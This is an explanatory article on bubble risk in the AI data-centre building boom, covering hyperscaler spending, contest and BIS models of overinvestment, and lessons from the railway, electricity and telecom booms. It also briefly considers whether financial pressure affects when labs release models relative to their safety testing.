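# Bubble risk in the AI data-centre boom and its effect on safety decisions

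## The AI building boom and what would make it a bubble

The AI building boom is the very large-scale construction of data centres for artificial intelligence, and the purchase of the chips and power equipment that fill them. It sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A few American technology companies do most of the spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect to spend a combined $720-740 billion in 2026, and at least two of the four have told investors to expect more in 2027. AI revenue is also growing fast, but people keep asking whether the boom is a bubble because nobody knows whether revenue will grow enough to repay that spending.

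### What the money buys

The central component is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. An ordinary computer processor handles a few streams of instructions very quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Chipmakers first sold GPUs for drawing video-game images, but the chips also suit AI models, whose arithmetic is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. People now often use "GPU" to mean AI chips in general, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

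The largest models need far more computing than one chip can supply, so operators stack GPUs in cabinets called racks and wire the racks together. A data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools the racks. AI has made the power and cooling much harder to provide. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the power draw of an older rack of ordinary processors at 5 to 10 kilowatts, which is low enough to cool with moving air. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A 200-megawatt campus holds about two thousand such racks and uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, at an almost constant rate day and night.

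Companies use these machines for training and inference. Training produces a model by having the computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers a little at a time until the model's predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model each time a user asks a question or sets it a task. Companies pay for training upfront and earn nothing from it until somebody uses the model. Inference costs them money with every answer, but customers pay for the answers.

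Training and inference also suit different places. Training can run far from any city, so companies put training campuses where they can get a lot of reliable power quickly. Users notice delay when they wait for a reply, so Van Nieuwerburgh expects much inference to stay closer to population centres. If demand shifts from training to inference, a remote training campus may be a poor substitute for one near a city.

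### Who pays whom

The money starts with the final customer, such as a law firm that pays for an AI assistant. The payment goes to an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops leading models. The lab rents much of its computing from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPUs. The hyperscaler or neocloud pays a chipmaker, usually Nvidia, along with builders and electricity suppliers. Often it also rents the building from a property developer or an investment fund.

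Credit partly explains why labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from hyperscalers. The big hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider them likely to repay, and lenders will finance a building with such a tenant. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating, and he judged that they could not have supported borrowing on this scale alone. Renting lets them in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness, but the hyperscaler then carries a risk that the lab's expected customers never materialise.

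In practice, some companies occupy more than one place in the chain. Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that signed new agreements with its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia, which sells chips to cloud companies, therefore also buys cloud services. Amazon resells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and owns a stake in Anthropic. Alphabet owns both data centres and the AI lab Google DeepMind. A fall in demand from final customers would reach most of these companies at about the same time, whatever their place in the chain.

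### The cost of one campus

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a 200-megawatt training campus shows where the money goes.

| Part | How the cost arises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 200 MW at $11 million per MW | $2.2bn |
| Power works | Substations, transmission, grid connection | $0.4bn |
| Computing equipment | 70% of 200 MW, at $40 million per MW | $5.6bn |
| Total | | $8.2bn |

The $8.2 billion estimate comes to $41 billion per gigawatt (a thousand megawatts). The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025) gave a similar figure, more than $40 billion, in October 2025. The estimate assumes that GPUs fill 70 percent of the campus's capacity and includes no equipment cost for the rest. If GPUs filled all of it, the campus would cost $10.6 billion, or $53 billion per gigawatt. Prices have also changed. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that in October Microsoft's finance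 chief, Amy Hood, mentioned higher memory and storage costs when explaining the company's spending. The $8.2 billion is therefore best read as a round number for a typical case.

About two-thirds of the money goes on equipment that wears out or dates quickly, and the companies' own figures are similar. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's running tally of the spending, quotes Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, on which the company said that 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment went on servers and networking equipment. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of this equipment over six years, and the cost of data centres over seven to forty. About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. A company that buys too many GPUs has perhaps six years for demand to catch up, whereas a railway company that overestimated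 demand could wait decades for traffic to grow.

### How much the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last more than a year, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Fitzgerald counted just over $210 billion of capital expenditure by the four biggest spenders from July to September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In the table, "guidance" means a company's forecast to its investors.

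| Company | July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance at the start of the year | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | about $640bn | $720–740bn |

These totals are only a rough measure of AI spending. They overstate it in Amazon's case, because the company's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter. Definitions also differ a little. Meta (2026) counts principal payments on finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases), and Amazon's figure for the quarter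 is nearly $3 billion lower without them. The table also leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and every campus that a hyperscaler rents from another builder. Meta, for example, owns only 20 percent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent to use them. These omissions understate AI spending, and the understatement will probably grow as companies rent more.

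The companies have not given spending figures for 2027. Amazon told investors it would "spend meaningfully more in 2027"; *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026) also reported this statement from the call. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites a research note in which analysts' forecasts for a wider group of technology companies reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $790 billion in 2026 and $404 billion in 2025.

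Companies can easily revise their spending guidance, as Microsoft did in October when it cut its own by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Contracts are harder to get out of, and at the end of September Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had yet to begin and other obligations. These commitments would make a sudden stop expensive, but they cannot be used to work out spending for 2027 because they run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as data centres.

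Until recently the four could pay for all this out of their ordinary business, but that is changing. Their combined free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year before. Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion over the same period, mainly because of AI investment. In the third quarter Alphabet spent 121 percent of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure, and Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion of stock. None of these companies is in distress, and Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in that quarter, but they now need outside money to build faster.

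### Three meanings of "bubble"

People who argue about an AI bubble often mean different things by "bubble". Some mean that investors are paying too much for shares, others that companies are building too many data centres or that borrowers will fail to repay their loans. One word covers all three because the three often occur together, but each can happen alone, as the example of the 200-megawatt campus shows.

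Overpricing means prices above what future earnings justify. The usual yardstick is the present value of those earnings,

V = E₁/(1+r) + E₂/(1+r)² + E₃/(1+r)³ + …

where E₁ is the earnings expected in the first year, E₂ in the second and so on, and r is the yearly return that investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose (the earnings are invented) that the $8.2 billion campus will earn $1.3 billion a year after running costs, for ten years, and then be worthless. With r at 8 percent, V is $8.7 billion, so the campus was worth building. Now let excited investors bid the shares of the company that owns it up to $13 billion. When the excitement passes, whoever bought at the top loses about $4.3 billion. Nobody built a surplus data centre, and if the owner never borrowed there is no loan to default on.

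Real cases are harder to judge because no one can observe future earnings. On 29 October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, erasing $500 billion of market value. Chittum (2026) pointed out in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and the company did not default on any debt. The fall shows how far a share price can drop while demand for data centres is strong and lenders are being repaid. I would be wary of taking it as proof that the old price was a bubble, because growth in Google's search business had also slowed, and bad news about search would lower even a sensible valuation.

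Overinvestment means building more than would maximise the total benefit to society after costs. Suppose the same campus has fairly priced shares and no debt, but $0.5 billion of its $1.3 billion in yearly earnings comes from customers who left a rival and are no better off, and the rival's own campus now stands partly empty. The owner still profits, because it spent $8.2 billion to get earnings worth $8.7 billion. Society gains only the other $0.8 billion a year, which is worth $5.4 billion, and uses up $8.2 billion of chips, concrete and labour to get it. This waste would happen even if investors understood all this and priced both companies correctly.

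Borrowers may also be unable to repay their debt, even when the investment is good. Suppose this time that all of the campus's business is new and its shares are fairly priced, but the owner paid for it with a $7 billion loan due in two years, planning to replace it with another. When the loan falls due, lenders are worried about something unrelated to AI and nobody will refinance it. The campus has earned $2.6 billion, as planned, but that is too little to repay the loan, so the owner defaults. The creditors take over a data centre that was worth building and may well repay them eventually. An owner that had used its own cash would have been unaffected. Default therefore depends on how much a company borrowed, when the money is due and who has promised to cover a shortfall, as well as on how good the investment was. Working out who must cover a shortfall gets complicated when the borrower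 is a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to own one project and owe its debt.

Shareholders could lose their money even if AI transforms the economy. Suppose that after the campus opens, a new generation of chips does the same work far more cheaply, and competition forces rents down until the campus earns $0.65 billion a year instead of $1.3 billion. Those earnings are worth $4.4 billion, so the investors have lost almost half of what they put in. Much of that loss has gone to the customers, who get the computing they wanted at a lower price. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that financial stress often followed railway and telecom booms when demand fell short of expectations or lenders pulled back, and people went on using the railways and the cables.

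### Two questions

Whether the boom is a bubble is three questions, about prices, debt and the amount of building, and they may have different answers. A separate question is whether the need to earn a return pushes companies to build and release AI systems regardless of safety.

It might seem that the second matters only if the answer to the first is yes, with desperate companies cutting corners as the money runs out. But the bills arrive in either case. A lab that finds a dangerous fault late in testing can hold the model back, and holding it back costs money. Spread over six years, the $5.6 billion of equipment on one campus costs about $78 million a month, and somebody has to bear that cost whether or not the new model is on sale. (Other work can fill some of the machines in the meantime, so the true cost of a delay is usually lower.)

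If the boom is sound, a company that delays a model by a month to finish safety tests gives up a month of good profits and perhaps loses some customers to a rival. If it is a bubble, the company may be short of cash and face impatient lenders. I don't think it is obvious which would tempt it more to release early. A bust could even ease the pressure by leaving less money to train the next model. A company can also lose a lot of its shareholders' money on half-empty data centres and still finish safety tests before every release.

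## Why competing firms may build too much

Economists use contest models to study the overinvestment that comes from taking a rival's customers. In these models, firms spend money to improve their chances of winning something they all want. Each firm makes a rational choice for itself, but together they spend too much.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose N identical firms compete for a prize worth V, such as the future profits of whichever company ends up dominating AI. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the losers don't get their money back. If one firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, that firm's expected profit is

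V·x/X − x

The firm goes on spending as long as an extra dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. If its rivals' spending stays the same, an extra dollar adds V(X − x)/X², so the firm stops where

V(X − x)/X² = 1

Because the firms are identical, each spends X/N. Putting X/N in place of x gives V(N − 1)/(NX) = 1, and therefore

X = V(N − 1)/N

With a prize of $1 trillion, two firms spend $500 billion between them and five firms spend $800 billion. The five could agree to spend $1 billion each, which would save $795 billion and leave each firm's chance of winning at 20 percent. But a firm that broke the agreement by spending $10 billion would raise its chance to 71 percent, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

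Competition also leaves firms less room to overestimate the prize. Two firms expect a combined profit of $500 billion, while five expect only $200 billion. If the prize turns out to be $700 billion, the two firms still make money as a group, but the five lose $100 billion. In general, N firms lose money as a group if the prize falls short of expectations by more than 1/N, which is half for two firms and a fifth for five.

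A new low-cost competitor can raise or lower total spending. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a commentary, gives the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose arrival could reduce the reward for leading but also make the leaders compete harder. In the formula, adding a sixth firm raises total spending from $800 billion to $833 billion if the prize stays at $1 trillion. If the added competition also cuts the prize to $900 billion, total spending falls to $750 billion.

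The weak point of this model is that it assumes a fixed prize. The winner gets $1 trillion whether the firms spend $5 billion or $800 billion, so nearly all the spending in the model is waste. In reality, the spending buys computers that people use. If firms just sell computing at the going price, a new data centre may lower that price, but customers gain what rival firms lose on each sale. Firms overbuild in the model's sense only if they spend more than customers' needs justify in order to win a dominant position.

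### The BIS model of the AI race

In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a model that applies this contest to AI. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) assumes that a few firms will take most of the market, so the contest has a few large prizes instead of one. In the model, firms can borrow and own stakes in one another, and they commit capital while AI's eventual productivity is still uncertain. A firm that spends more lowers its rivals' chances of a dominant position. That loss falls on the rivals, so the firm spends more than the technology's benefit to society would justify.

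Firms in the model also commit early to gain a head start. Take the $8.2 billion campus from the previous section, and suppose (the odds are invented) that it has an equal chance of being worth $13 billion, if demand for AI is strong, or $4.4 billion, if demand is weak. A company that builds today gains $0.5 billion on average. A company that could wait until it knew how strong demand was would build only if it was strong, and would gain $2.4 billion on average, less the cost of the delay. But if a rival builds first and takes the customers, the company that waited gets nothing. Both therefore build now, and if demand is weak, each owns a campus worth about half what it cost.

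Shortages add to the pressure to build quickly. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the BIS annual report, describes growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Firms may respond by signing long contracts for future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

Debt makes the weak case worse. Suppose each company borrowed $7 billion against its campus. Neither can repay, so the lenders try to sell. Racks of liquid-cooled GPUs have little use outside AI, and the natural buyers, other AI companies, are short of money for the same reason as the borrowers. Shleifer and Vishny described this problem in 1992 in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, which *The AI investment race* cites. A campus worth $4.4 billion to a healthy operator might fetch only $3 billion. Other lenders then see their own collateral lose value and may refuse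 to renew loans, which forces more sales. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from forced sales grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts.

Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to fit company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which the paper describes as conservative, investment was about 1.5 times the efficient level, so a third of it was excess. Investment rose to about three times the efficient level, making two-thirds of it excess, where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. The four biggest spenders expect to spend $720-740 billion in 2026. A third of that is about $240 billion and two-thirds is about $490 billion, although the model's ratios do not describe any single year.

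The simple contest suggests why elasticity matters so much. If lower prices bring in plenty of new business, a larger build-out earns more in total. Otherwise, the firms are competing for a nearly fixed sum. Records of how much more computing customers bought after each price cut by AI companies could help show which case is closer to the truth, provided researchers could separate the effect of price from that of better models.

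The assumption that a few firms will take most of the market has some support. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, published by SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, puts ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 60 percent in 2024, and only a handful of firms make the underlying models. But a winner must also keep its customers long enough to recover what it spent, and cloud companies that resell several labs' models, as Amazon does, make switching easier. Market shares and profit margins over several years would therefore be better evidence than one year's share. If customers keep switching freely, winning the market is worth less than the competing firms assume. Firms that realised this would spend less and so lose less than the others.

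### If AI disappoints

The BIS annual report uses the same model to compare two scenarios for the whole sector. It calculates net economic surplus, which is revenue minus capital expenditure and debt payments, for capital expenditure of about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In "AI delivers", firms earn the full revenue. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50 percent lower, some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs break up, and indebted firms have to sell assets. The surplus shrinks as firms commit more capital, and in "AI disappoints" it can fall below zero.

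The simple contest gives a similar result. If the prize turns out to be $500 billion instead of $1 trillion, two firms break even as a group and five lose $300 billion. The 50 percent figure is an assumption, which BIS does not present as a forecast. Both results come from one model, so the scenario adds no independent evidence that firms are overbuilding.

One firm's failure could bring down others. AI companies are often one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders, partly through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys its products. In a network analysis, Rungcharoenkitkul traces losses along these links and finds that a single failure can spread, especially in more concentrated networks.

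Relying on one large customer can be riskier than relying on several smaller ones. Suppose a cloud company can survive a loss of $20 billion. If one lab owes it $50 billion and fails, and the cloud company recovers half, it loses $25 billion and fails too. If five labs owe it $10 billion each, one failure costs it only $5 billion at the same recovery rate. But if weak demand ruins all five, it again loses $25 billion. Researchers would need the terms of the deals to measure the real danger, and companies disclose those terms poorly.

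In January, other BIS economists judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to the economy and to financial stability looked moderate, although the boom depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). Their judgement is compatible with the July model, which shows how a disappointment could do damage but doesn't establish that one is likely.

### Price swings without irrational investors

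Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argued that share prices can soar and then collapse around a new technology even when investors make good use of everything they know, so a crash after a boom doesn't prove that investors acted irrationally.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic that they had set out in earlier papers. Take a company that will earn $10 billion next year, with earnings growing 4 percent a year forever. If investors require a return of 8 percent, the company is worth $10 billion/(0.08 − 0.04), or $250 billion. Suppose instead that growth will be either 2 percent or 6 percent, with equal chances. The company is worth $167 billion at 2 percent growth and $500 billion at 6 percent, an average of $333 billion. Average growth is unchanged, but the uncertainty has raised the price by a third. If growth turns out to be 2 percent, the shares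 lose half their value, even though $333 billion was a fair price beforehand.

The 2009 paper adds that the kind of risk investors face changes as a technology becomes more likely to spread. While few businesses use the technology, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and an investor who owns many different shares would barely notice. Once it seems likely to spread through the economy, its failure would hurt nearly every company at once. Owning many different shares no longer protects investors from that risk, so they require a higher return. If the required return on the steady company rises from 8 to 10 percent, its value drops from $250 billion to $167 billion with no change in expected earnings. Good news about the technology raises share prices at first, but the higher required return later pulls them down. The effect is strongest for technologies that are very uncertain and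 spread quickly.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute the part about risk. Using Pástor and Veronesi's baseline settings, they get a bubble only when firms must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Bubbles are not a natural result when firms can adopt at any time. They also found no evidence of the mechanism's distinctive pattern in the dotcom boom. These findings are a serious problem for the 2009 explanation, but the arithmetic of uncertain growth does not depend on that explanation.

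Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI shares by checking whether those shares move more closely with the rest of the market as businesses adopt AI. They would have to define "the rest of the market" carefully, because the 30 largest companies made up 56 percent of the S&P 500 index of American shares in March 2026, and several of those are AI companies.

Share prices can fall a long way even when investors set them rationally. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a column in Advisor Perspectives, explains that Pástor and Veronesi's models cannot show when the AI boom will end or whether it will end badly, but do suggest that share prices will fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Economists writing for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, go further and conclude from research on past technological revolutions that a correction is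 likely. Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model gives that forecast limited support, because investors in the model cannot predict the bubble.

### Why firms might build too little

Competing firms ignore the losses they impose on rivals, but they also ignore benefits they cannot charge for. In the previous section's example of overinvestment, society gained only $0.8 billion a year from the $8.2 billion campus, too little to justify the cost. If a drug company used the campus to find a better medicine, however, patients and other researchers might gain more than they paid. The campus would be worth building for society if these outside benefits exceeded about $0.42 billion a year. If they were larger still, society would benefit from some campuses that no company could run at a profit.

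Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate of 1.5 therefore depends on how large a social return the model assumes. Counting benefits to outsiders that the model leaves out would lower the ratio, and could mean that firms build too little. The evidence on benefits is mixed. The BIS annual report cites studies in which AI often cut the time particular tasks took by 20 to 50 percent, but estimates of its effect on productivity growth across the economy are below one percentage point a year. To weigh the two effects, researchers could compare what businesses gain from adopting AI with what they pay for it, and find out how many of a new data centre's customers came from rivals.

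Rapid progress in AI could also make today's plans too small. If AI systems could produce new knowledge and improve themselves, growth would no longer depend on how fast people have ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), discussed by BIS, argue that growth could keep accelerating if AI becomes a close enough substitute for human labour. Computing might then be worth far more than companies or their lenders now expect. But Jones and Tonetti (2026), also discussed by BIS, argue that where tasks depend heavily on one another, the slowest to improve holds back the rest. A company with much faster software may still have to wait for work that only people can do.

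Even very capable AI might not repay the investment. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that automation could shrink the consumer market on which the returns depend. As machines replace workers, income moves from wages, which people mostly spend, into further AI investment. Firms that expect fewer customers no longer find it worthwhile to automate more tasks. In the BIS simulation of this case, growth rises and then falls below its historical rate of 2 percent a year, even though the technology has not reached a limit. A fall in wages as a share of income, together with weak consumer spending, would be an early sign of this. The case for building more would be stronger if growth sped up across many industries and consumer spending kept pace.

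## What earlier investment booms show

Contest models explain why companies might build too much, but not how often they do or how it ends. Earlier booms offer some evidence on both. The closest parallels to AI are British railways in the 1840s, American electricity companies in the 1920s, and telecoms and internet firms between 1996 and 2002. Each time, investors paid for a network that the public used for decades, but many of them lost most of their money.

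### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, much of it from a smaller boom in the 1830s that had turned out well. Two good harvests and low interest rates then left people with money to invest, and traffic was rising fast. Passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose 41 percent between 1843 and 1846, while their track grew by only 25 percent (Campbell 2010, *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*). Companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

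Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Many bought partly paid shares, paying a small deposit and promising the rest in instalments, known as calls, as the work went on. In a hypothetical case, an investor pays a £5 deposit on a £50 share. If investors come to expect the fully paid share to be worth £55, the £5 stake is worth £10. If they expect it to be worth £45, the stake is worth nothing and the holder still owes £45. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these shares amplified the boom by letting many schemes raise money at once, and that the later calls pushed prices down.

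Railway share prices peaked long before construction did. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, uses a share price index that fell 64 percent between July 1845 and October 1849. Construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached £44 million, or 7.3 percent of GDP. Companies had already spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for none. Even in 1850 they spent more on construction than in any year before 1845.

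Odlyzko estimates that investors' hopes implied railway revenue would rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850. It reached £15 million in 1852. Part of the gap reflects lines that were never built, but the new lines also did worse than expected. They cost about 50 percent more than planned, their revenue was 30 to 40 percent below forecast, and running costs took half of that revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. Because these errors compound, a line officially forecast to earn 7 percent a year on its capital would have earned about 2.5 percent, when government debt paid close to 3 percent.

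Railway forecasters estimated a line's revenue by counting the people and goods already moving by road and canal along its route. This method had an excellent record from the 1830s, but it did not account for competition between railways, which mattered much more once promoters were planning lines all over the country. In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey from which investors could have seen that the industry as a whole would earn poor profits, but they went on building.

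Odlyzko calls this a collective hallucination, while Campbell thinks the shares were reasonably priced. Campbell compared railways with banks, docks, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks. After he allowed for current dividends and risk, railway shares were significantly more expensive in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the method. Once he also allowed for later dividend growth, they were not significantly more expensive in any week. But investors at the time could only guess at that growth, and the sample covers only railways already running in 1843 and their successors, so it doesn't show whether people overpaid for the new lines. Both accounts may be partly right, since a country can build too many railways while the shares of the old ones are fairly priced.

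Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her £50 shares had risen to £120 and since fallen to £20. Bondholders and owners of preference shares, who were paid before ordinary shareholders, nearly always did well. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, by Campbell and Turner, found very few naive investors in the records. Insiders put in a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

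The railways themselves succeeded in the long run. Their revenue reached £109 million in 1905, well above what investors had hoped for in the 1840s. Critics then and since have had good reason to call the network inefficient, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced a worse one.

### American electricity companies in the 1920s

The electricity boom had firmer demand behind it. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930, and power companies more than doubled their output over the decade. Large power stations made cheaper electricity than small ones, so merging local companies into bigger systems made sense. Financiers such as Samuel Insull in Chicago did this through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, and they set up holding companies that owned other holding companies.

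To see what the stacking did, suppose a power company pays for $100 million of assets with $60 million of bonds and $40 million of shares. A holding company buys all the shares, using $24 million of bonds and $16 million from its own shareholders. A second holding company buys all the first one's shares for $16 million, using $9.6 million of bonds and $6.4 million from its shareholders. The second company's shareholders now control $100 million of power stations and wires with an investment of $6.4 million.

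If the power company earns $8 million a year before interest and all the bonds pay 6 percent, the bondholders at the three levels take $5.6 million. The other $2.4 million goes to the shareholders at the top, a return of 37 percent. A 20 percent fall in earnings cuts the top shareholders' income by two-thirds. If earnings fall by 30 percent, those shareholders get nothing and the top company cannot quite pay its interest.

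By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity business. American power output fell by about 14 percent between 1929 and 1932, a mild drop by the standards of the Depression. But the Dow Jones index of utility shares lost almost nine-tenths of its value, and spending on new construction fell by more than four-fifths between 1930 and 1933. Insull's main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in 1932, and his shareholders, many of them small savers, lost heavily. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies failed.

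Most of the power companies kept running even when the companies that owned them failed. By 1935 Americans were using more electricity than in 1929, so the forecasts of demand were wrong by a few years at most. The damage came mainly from the owners' layers of debt, though the Depression would have hurt the industry even without them. The 1920s are therefore weak evidence that companies overbuild, but a good example of how a modest fall in income can ruin owners who have borrowed heavily.

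### Telecoms and the internet, 1996–2002

Web browsers brought the internet to the general public in the mid-1990s, and a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to new competitors. Start-ups sold shares and high-interest bonds to pay for laying fibre-optic cable, often along the same routes as their rivals.

Many of their plans relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, repeated it for years. Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 12.6 each year. Traffic did grow roughly that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but after that it only about doubled each year, as Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then both at AT&T, worked out from network data in 1998. Over five years, traffic grows 32-fold if it doubles every year and more than 300,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

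Laying some spare fibre was sensible, because most of the expense was in digging the trench and extra strands cost little. But while companies were laying cable for traffic that didn't exist, engineers learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of fibre already in the ground. Common estimates from 2001 and 2002 were that less than 5 percent of American long-haul fibre was in use. The price of carrying data collapsed, and so did the revenue that was meant to repay the bonds.

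Equipment makers added to the telecom boom by lending customers the money to buy from them. A maker that sells $100 million of equipment on credit can report $100 million of revenue at once. If the customer later fails and the maker recovers only $20 million, it loses $80 million on the loan as well as the customer's future orders. Lucent, then the largest American maker, had committed about $8 billion to customer loans and loan guarantees by late 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that connected offices by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

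Circular financing in AI looks similar, but according to BIS, chipmakers and hyperscalers mostly take shares in their customers. Unlike loans, shares have no repayment date that could force a struggling customer into default. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses its stake and the customer's orders.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index lost more than 70 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. American telecoms companies had roughly halved their capital expenditure by 2003. WorldCom, which had hidden billions of dollars of costs through false accounting, went bankrupt in July 2002. Shareholders, bondholders, suppliers and hundreds of thousands of workers lost the most. Buyers paid a fraction of what the failed networks had cost, and some of that fibre later carried online video.

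### Spending as a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh gives average yearly US investment as a share of GDP, which is one way to compare the size of these booms with that of the AI boom.

| Investment | Years | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
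| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

Other sources give very different figures, and the choice of years explains much of the difference. British railway spending reached 7.3 percent of GDP in 1847. Odlyzko's yearly data give an average of 4.1 percent for 1844–50 and 2.4 percent for 1835–54, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for American railroads. The AI boom would look small if its average were compared with the British peak, but enormous if its best year were compared with a 25-year average. Van Nieuwerburgh's period for electrification ends in 1925, so it misses the peak of the holding-company boom.

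The AI figure is the only projection in the table. Van Nieuwerburgh starts from announced and planned American data centres, which could add as much as 200 gigawatts by 2032. At $41 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $8.2 trillion, an average of 2.8 percent of GDP over eight years, allowing for economic growth. If companies build only half of that capacity, the average falls to 1.4 percent, below the figures for both railroads and highways. Developers often announce more than they build, so the 2.8 percent is better treated as a high case.

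The comparison also depends on whose GDP is used. The four biggest spenders expect to spend about 2.3 percent of American GDP in 2026, or 0.6 percent of world GDP. The first figure somewhat overstates investment in the United States, because these companies also build abroad.

The investor Paul Kedrosky, who ranks AI among the five largest capital-spending bubbles in history, told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI makes up 50 to 80 percent of GDP growth, depending on the quarter and the source. Spending worth 1 or 2 percent of GDP can account for most of a year's growth because a rich economy grows by only 2 or 3 percent in an ordinary year.

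### Goldfarb and Kirsch's four factors

The business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch looked for features that separate technologies with bubbles from technologies without them. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a book from 2019, studied 58 technologies and picked out four factors:

- uncertainty about how the technology will make money, and for whom
- pure-play investments, meaning companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology
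- a story about the technology that is easy to tell and to believe
- novice investors who can easily buy in

AI clearly meets the first and third. Economists' estimates of its effect on growth vary enormously, and nobody knows whether the profits will go to labs, cloud companies, chipmakers or their customers. As for the story, the technology historian Lee Vinsel says in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) that bubbles tend to form around technologies the public sees as transformative from the start. People have talked about AI that way for decades.

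The other two are less clear. Investors can buy shares in neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and in Nvidia, which now depends mostly on AI. But the biggest spenders also sell advertising, groceries and office software, so their shares are only partly a bet on AI. Beginners can buy any of these shares on a phone, and many more people own them through index funds. But holding an index fund in a pension is hardly speculation, and showing that beginners are driving prices would require investor records like those Campbell and Turner used.

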